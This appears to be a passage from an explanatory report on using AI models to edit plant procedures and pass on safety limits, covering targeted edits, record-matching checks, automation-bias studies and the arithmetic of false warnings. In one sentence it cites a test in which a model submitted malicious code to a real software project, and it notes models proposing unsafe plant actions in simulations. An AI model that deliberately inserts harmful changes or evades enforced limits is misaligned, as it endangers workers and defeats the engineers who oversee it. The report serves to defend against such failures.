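In a targeted edit, the model proposes only the words to replace, and an ordinary program makes the replacement. This carries less risk than regenerating the file because the model never has to copy the rest. Suppose each token a model writes has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error in n tokens is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong, a regenerated procedure of 5,000 tokens would contain an error about 5% of the time, compared with 0.02% for a replacement of 20 tokens. These figures are only an illustration, because they treat errors as independent, and real errors come in clusters, as the large failures in DELEGATE-52 show.

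Regenerating a file can also undo someone else's work. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that reads a file, changes its title and saves the whole file again. If a co-author has revised another section in the meantime, the agent's older copy overwrites the revision. Similarly, if a plant engineer corrected 9.0 to 8.0 while a model was reformatting an earlier copy, saving the model's version would restore the 9.0.

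A short list of changes is also easier to review. If an engineer asks for one clearer warning and the list contains two changes, the second will stand out, even if it only changes 8.0 to 9.0. In a regenerated file with new wording on every page, the same change is one difference among hundreds. A program should make the list by comparing the two files, because a model may not mention everything it altered. The reviewer still has to judge each change, since an edit can be in the right place and still be wrong. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026), which studies models that write explicit lists of edits, warns that neither a valid format nor a confident model guarantees the correct meaning.

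Targeted edits also need enforced limits. Chen and colleagues built a system that fixes in advance which version and files a model may edit, how many lines may change, and which exact phrases must stay. The model cannot loosen these limits while it works. They tested the system on documents in LaTeX, a text format common in science, by planting faults between the edit and the final save. Two kinds of targeted edit without such limits saved 132 and 120 faults in 180 runs each. The system saved none and completed 84 to 89% of the tasks. Replacing the whole file also saved none but completed fewer than 5%. The formal result was inconclusive because one setup failed, and the test shows only that the system blocks the kinds of faults that were planted.

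For the vessel, the protected phrase could be "maximum operating pressure 8.0 bar". The system would then reject a redraft containing 9.0. It would also protect a wrong limit, so an engineer has to check the starting version first. Such checks matter even if models become very accurate, because a model's harmful edits may not be accidental. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which a model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

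Some jobs can't be done with a few small replacements. When a plant moves a manual into a new template, the model can decide where each passage belongs and a program can copy the text. A translation rewrites all the text, so someone must check every safety value against the original.

A targeted edit can also change too little. *LEDGER* (2026) points out that editing one part of a long document can leave related parts inconsistent with it. If the plant approves lowering a vessel's pressure limit from 8.0 to 7.5 bar and the model changes only the operating step, a summary table twenty pages later may still give 8.0. The list of changes would look correct to the reviewer because it contains exactly what the engineer requested. Before approving the edit, the reviewer should search the whole manual for the old limit and decide whether each remaining 8.0 refers to that vessel.

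## What an assistant should check before it passes on a safety value

If a reviewer misses an altered limit, the next person who could notice the change is the worker who asks the assistant for the limit. Recent experiments suggest that many people accept wrong advice from a language model, even when they know the subject and can see the source. Most checks should therefore happen before the answer reaches the worker.

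### Would the worker notice?

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors who treat skin diseases a RAG assistant that shows the passages behind its answers. Each doctor worked through 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer, rated whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

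In 48 cases, the doctor had started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. The doctors' ratings of the passages went with a large difference in what they did next:

| Doctor's rating of the passages | Cases | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the wrong answer | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| None supported it | 25 | 23 (92%) |

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing and unconvincing passages at random. Harder questions may have made the passages more convincing and the doctors less certain.

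Plant workers could do worse than the doctors did. A worker who checks the source page for an altered pressure limit will find 9.0 bar given for the right vessel in the right table, whereas no passage could truly have proved a wrong medical answer. The doctors had also committed to an answer, while a worker usually asks because they don't know the limit. However, an experienced operator may remember running the vessel at 8.0 bar, and can consult gauges, alarms and colleagues.

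*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial, gives firmer evidence that wrong advice does harm. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference material. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The drop was probably larger than this average on the three cases with wrong recommendations.

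All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to judge AI output critically. The course did not fully protect them. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a task closer to looking up a limit. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as the year in which a country first recognized internet access as a basic right. A chatbot displayed an answer to each, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could open a web search with one click, yet many accepted wrong answers. Some always checked and others never did, depending mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots and little on the answer itself. People also agreed more often with wrong answers from a chatbot that wrote in a warm style with emojis, so a plant has good reason to choose one that writes plainly.

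Links help only if people open them. In a user study described in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time. People can also miss errors when they have the original at hand. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to summarize a 700-word article with a model that had changed 11 of the article's facts. Participants who let more of these errors through tended to copy long passages, while those who read carefully at the start tended to let fewer through.

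The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were also less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. None of these studies tested plant workers, who face more serious consequences and may be more careful. But a plant would be unwise to rely on a worker opening a second document to check every limit.

### Marking numbers that match a record

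An assistant can at least check that the number it shows matches the one in the plant's records. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a way to do this, developed at the World Bank for economic statistics. A database supplies each value with an identifier, a description, the thing it belongs to, a date and a unit. The language model attaches the identifier to the number in its answer. A separate program then looks up the record and compares the two values.

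If they match, the program marks the number as verified; otherwise, it shows a warning. A number without an identifier gets no mark. The language model cannot add the mark itself, so writing "verified" beside an invented limit has no effect.

What counts as a match depends on a rule that the operator of the system chooses. For a recorded limit of 8.0 bar, the options would work like this:

| Rule | What it would accept |
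|---|---|
| Exact match | 8.0 bar only |
| Listed conversions | 800 kPa |
| Rounding to whole numbers | Anything that rounds to 8, such as 8.4 bar |
| 10% tolerance | "About 8.8 bar" |

Solatorio suggests requiring drug doses to match the source exactly, and the same rule suits safety values, with a short list of approved conversions. Exact matching can produce needless warnings. In one example, the database gave the Philippines' economic growth as 5.69201612823412%, and the program flagged the model's reasonable rounding to 5.69%. A plant can avoid this by storing each limit exactly as workers should read it.

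The mark proves only that the value matches a chosen source, "not ultimate truth". If someone has changed the stored limit to 9.0, the program will mark 9.0 as verified. A digital signature on the record could expose a change made after signing, but not a value that was already wrong when an approver signed it.

The comparison also covers only the number, not the sentence around it. The number will still match if the model attaches the identifier of a neighboring vessel whose limit really is 9.0 bar, or if it calls a maximum a minimum. The method does not yet cover calculated values, such as the 2 bar between the limit and the relief valve's setting. Solatorio proves the method's formal properties but leaves testing how readers respond to the marks for later work.

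### Keeping the decision outside the model

Other designs apply fixed rules to what a model recommends. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) limits the model to observing the plant and making proposals. Ordinary programs check each proposal against the piping and instrumentation diagrams, the drawings that show how a plant's equipment connects. They check, for example, whether the named valve exists, whether the control system can move it, and what moving it would affect downstream.

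Across the simulated scenarios, models proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70% of runs. The programs checked proposals for errors about the plant's structure and for actions on a forbidden list, and they caught every instance of both. A controller setting of 9.0 bar contains no structural error, because the controller exists and can be set to that pressure. The programs would reject it only if the list ruled out settings above 8.0 bar.

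*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider set of rules for testing industrial advice. An engineer writes a profile of the plant, covering its hazards, procedures and limits on who may do what. A proposed action must then pass separate checks on its completeness, the evidence for it, the understanding of the hazard it reflects, the authority behind it and its physical consequences, and it is disqualified if it fails any of them.

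The framework gives no score to a proposal without valid evidence. The evidence score has a weight of 0.15 in the framework's formula, so if the formula applied to every proposal, one with no valid evidence but perfect scores elsewhere would receive 0.85. An assistant that passes on safety values needs to be just as strict, because a clear explanation and a working link can't make up for using the wrong vessel's limit.

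The framework also accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as correct responses when the evidence is poor or the system lacks authority. One test case, on a distillation column, requires the system to pass the decision to someone else. The first release covers only that column and one reactor. The framework evaluates advice before use and is not a live safeguard.

Fixed rules are easier to test than a model's judgment because they run the same way every time. They still depend on complete and accurate records, and Misra and colleagues warn that an incomplete or incorrect plant profile can produce misleading verdicts.

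### An order of checks

The order below is based on the accidents, experiments and rules described so far. It is not a published standard and has not been tested as a whole. The last column applies to a case in which someone has changed the vessel's limit from 8.0 to 9.0 bar, but only in a revision of the procedure that looks approved.

| Step | Check | Result for the altered limit |
|---|---|---|
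| 1 | Identify the equipment, the unit of measurement and the operating conditions | No problem |
| 2 | Confirm that the revision is approved and in effect for this vessel today | No problem, if the paperwork is complete |
| 3 | Copy the value exactly | 9.0 bar, as written |
| 4 | Compare it with independent records | The engineer's calculation gives 8.0 bar |
| 5 | Test whether the values make sense together | The limit is above the 8.5 bar alarm |
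| 6 | Look for a reduced margin and a matching approval | The margin has halved, with no technical basis on file |
| 7 | Answer, report a conflict or withhold the value | Withhold the 9.0 and refer the question |

The assistant should first identify the vessel, because comparing the wrong records can hide an error or make a correct value look wrong. At Texas City, for example, the nearby drum's relief valve could have seemed to confirm the tower's outdated limit. If the worker hasn't said which vessel they mean, the assistant should ask before it searches.

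An assistant has to include the scale when it passes on a pressure limit, because the unit's name may not identify it. Many gauges show pressure above that of the atmosphere, while some calculations measure from a vacuum. A pressure of 8.0 bar on the first scale is about 9.0 bar on the second. A document that gives the limit as 9.0 bar may therefore be correct, but a worker who reads it and sets the pressure to 9.0 bar on an ordinary gauge may exceed the limit.

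In step 2, the latest revision number is not enough, because a revision may not have taken effect yet. In step 3, an ordinary program should then copy the stored value. Solatorio's exact match suits this step well.

For step 4, the assistant should count separate origins, not documents. The relief valve's data sheet alone would allow an operating limit of 9.0, so the assistant has to use the engineer's calculation to settle the question. If the library doesn't include the calculation, the assistant should list the comparison with it as not done.

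Step 5 is simple enough for a fixed rule. For this vessel, the values should satisfy:

operating limit < alarm setting < relief valve setting

The approved values pass because the 8.0 bar limit is below the 8.5 bar alarm, which is below the 10 bar relief valve setting. The altered limit of 9.0 bar fails because it is 0.5 bar above the alarm. Checking it against only the relief valve would not have revealed the problem, since 9.0 bar is still below 10 bar.

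The rule misses increases that keep the limit below the alarm. Raising the limit from 8.0 to 8.4 bar passes, although it cuts the margin to the relief valve from 2 bar to 1.6. The rule also misses an edit that raises the limit to 9.0 and the alarm to 9.5. A failure shows only that at least one number is wrong, so a hurried reader could wrongly resolve the conflict by raising the alarm. Some plants set alarms below the limit to give operators time to respond, so the rule must come from the plant's own design.

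Step 6 covers changes that leave the numbers in a sensible order. Going from 8.0 to 8.4 would show up here as a 20% loss of margin, and the assistant could look for the management-of-change record that explains it. It should calculate the margin from the equipment's present settings, even if nobody has edited the procedure. At Texas City the old limit stayed at 70 psig while the lowest relief valve setting fell to 40:

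40 − 70 = −30 psig

A negative margin is a clear reason to stop. For a minimum, such as the lowest safe temperature, the subtraction is reversed, so lowering the number reduces the margin.

These checks only detect conflicts among the plant's records, so a limit can pass all of them and still be unsafe, as the published curve at Anacortes was.

### When to withhold the value

If all the relevant records agree, the assistant can give the number with its unit, the vessel's name, the revision and a link. It should also name the records it compared, as in "Matches the limit calculation; alarm and relief valve settings are consistent", because this gives a worker more information than a green tick.

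Sometimes one document gives a different value from the others, but the right value is still clear. Suppose the procedure, the calculation and the alarm list all support 8.0 bar, while an old training sheet gives 9.0 bar. The assistant can answer 8.0 bar and mention the training sheet, so that a worker who has seen it knows which value to use.

The case for withholding the limit is stronger with the altered procedure. The current approved document gives 9.0 bar, and the assistant has no authority to overrule it. The assistant also should not substitute 8.0 bar without saying so, because a model that silently corrects documents can also replace a right value with a wrong one. It could usefully reply that the limit in the procedure conflicts with the 8.5 bar alarm, that nobody should raise the pressure based on that limit, and that the engineer responsible for the vessel has to confirm the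 limit.

Whether that reply should show the 9.0 is debatable. An engineer needs to see both figures, and a worker can open the procedure anyway. But someone under pressure to increase production may pick the figure that suits them. It seems safer to show an engineer the full comparison and tell the worker at the controls what is in dispute, without presenting 9.0 as an option.

The assistant should also withhold a value when it can't identify the equipment, when it finds no revision in force, or when the only source is a file from outside document control. It should state in its reply whether the problem is missing evidence or a conflict.

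If the assistant withholds a number, the worker still needs to know what to do in the meantime. For a maximum pressure, staying at a lower confirmed pressure will often be sensible. But a lower value isn't always safer, and operators at Texas City had a real reason to fear a low level in the tower, which could damage the furnace. Each plant therefore needs to decide in advance, for each important value, whether workers should hold, reduce or shut down until the value is confirmed.

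The reply should name a role that someone fills at night and on weekends, and give a phone number. Whoever fills that role has to be responsible for that limit. The crew's leader at Tokaimura apparently asked a colleague who wasn't responsible for it.

### How many warnings would be real?

A check that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false warnings if wrong values are rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 safety values in its documents, 100 of which are wrong, and a check flags 90% of the wrong values and 2% of the correct ones. It would flag 90 wrong values and 1,998 correct ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rates.

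The check flags 90 wrong values and 1,998 correct ones (2% of 99,900). The share of flags that are real is:

90 / (90 + 1,998) = 4.3%

An engineer who investigates the flagged values will find an error about once in every 23 attempts. Suppose the company runs a second check, with the same error rates, on only those values. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it will flag 81 of the 90 wrong values again and about 40 of the 1,998 correct ones. About two-thirds of the values still flagged will then be wrong. However, the company will miss 19 wrong values instead of 10, because the second check clears 9 that the first one flagged.

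The second check removes false flags mainly because it is independent of the first. If both checks use the same outdated list of alarm settings, every false flag caused by that list will survive the second check. The table shows the effect of a shared source, such as this list, causing some of the false flags, assuming that the second check still catches 90% of the wrong values.

| False flags from a shared source | Wrong values flagged | Correct values flagged | Flags that are real |
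|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| 10% | 81 | 236 | 26% |
| 50% | 81 | 1,019 | 7% |
| All | 81 | 1,998 | 4% |

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. In the last row, the second check clears no false flags and loses nine real ones.

Checks that share a source can also miss the same errors. Suppose the company runs both checks on every value and investigates any value that either check flags. If the checks were independent, together they would miss only 1 of the 100 wrong values, but they would also wrongly flag about 3,960 correct values. However, the 10 wrong values that passed the first check may have passed because a clerk had copied them into the list it used. If the second check uses the same list, it will pass all 10 too.

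A company can keep the flags that fail the second check and review them last. If an engineer spends 15 minutes on each flag, the 121 that pass both checks would take about 30 hours, while all 2,088 from the first check would take 522 hours, or about 13 working weeks. Reviewing the 121 first would find most of the errors early, and the engineer would still reach the other nine errors while reviewing the rest.

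The calculation also shows why a language model alone makes a poor checker. If it wrongly rejected 22% of correct values, as GPT-5.4 Pro did with true statements in Aarnes and Setty's test, the company would get roughly 22,000 false flags, and only about 1 flag in 245 would mark a real error. The rate at a plant could be very different. If the values are already in a database, ordinary software can check a rule such as "the limit must be below the alarm" without a language model.

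### What could go wrong with the checks

Checking could give false reassurance. In the example with a single check, 97,912 values pass and 10 of them are wrong. A value that passes is about ten times less likely to be wrong than one picked at random before the check. But if the assistant labels every passed value as verified, it will also label those 10 errors as verified, and workers may look at them less carefully than they would without the label.

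*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. But Chanda and colleagues found that doctors deferred to a wrong answer more often when a source seemed to support it. These findings can both be true because a source protects readers when they can see that it doesn't support the answer, and a plausible edit to the source removes that chance.

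It is better for an assistant to name the records it compared, and any that were missing, than to use a general label. This may still make an answer seem more complete than it is. A plant should test the wording by giving workers some altered limits in a training exercise and counting how many they question.

Comparing documents during an emergency could delay the answer. An operator whose vessel has reached 9.3 bar, with the pressure still rising, needs to know what to do immediately. The plant can avoid most of the delay by running the comparisons whenever it adds or changes a document and storing the results. The assistant then only has to look up the result when the operator asks.

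Some conflicts over a value will still be unresolved when an emergency comes. The reply should then begin with the approved emergency step and the person to call, followed by the disputed number. Waiting for confirmation can also cause harm, and Misra and colleagues count an unsafe delay as a possible reason for rejecting a recommendation. If operators can't respond to rising pressure until the assistant answers, the plant has a more serious problem than a wrong document, so alarms, relief valves and the crew's training have to work without the assistant.

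Too many warnings would soon become ineffective. A standing notice that the assistant may be wrong is easy to add but seems to have little effect. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which the sentence "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice. In another experiment, with 400 participants, a disclaimer and other measures reduced reliance on wrong advice in some conditions, but generally left people no better at telling good advice from bad. Specific information looks more promising. In a study of three kinds of task, people found more errors after reading where the AI system tended to fail.

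A warning that the 9.0 bar limit conflicts with the 8.5 bar alarm is preferable to a caution under every answer. The 1,998 false flags in the example should go to engineers as a list to work through. A worker should see a warning only when the value they asked about has an unresolved conflict.

Staff in document control may object, with good reason, that these checks are their job. A plant needs one authority for its limits, and an assistant that disputes approved documents could leave workers unsure whether to follow the assistant or the documents. Engineers might also check their revisions less thoroughly if they expect software to catch mistakes. If document control worked perfectly, most of the conflicts would never reach the assistant.

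Document control normally deals with one document at a time, when somebody changes it, so it can miss a limit that new equipment has made wrong, as happened at Texas City. An assistant that searches the whole library is in a good position to find such a limit. The assistant also chooses which passage to base each answer on, and document control never reviews that choice.

A Canadian case suggests that an assistant's owner can't avoid responsibility for a wrong answer simply by pointing to a correct document elsewhere. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although another part of the website was correct. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the company responsible. The case didn't involve an employee or a safety limit, so it sets no rule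 for plants. Still, a worker who receives 9.0 bar from the company's own assistant has at least as much reason to trust it as the customer had to trust the chatbot.

It would be sensible for document control and the responsible engineer to make every decision about the limit, and for the assistant's owner to be accountable for whether the assistant finds the right document, copies it correctly and reports conflicts. The assistant should never edit the procedure. When two figures conflict, it should send the document's owner both figures, their sources and the time of the question, and the plant should track the report until someone closes it. Until then, the plant also has to mark the procedure as disputed, because workers who read it on paper will still see 9.0.
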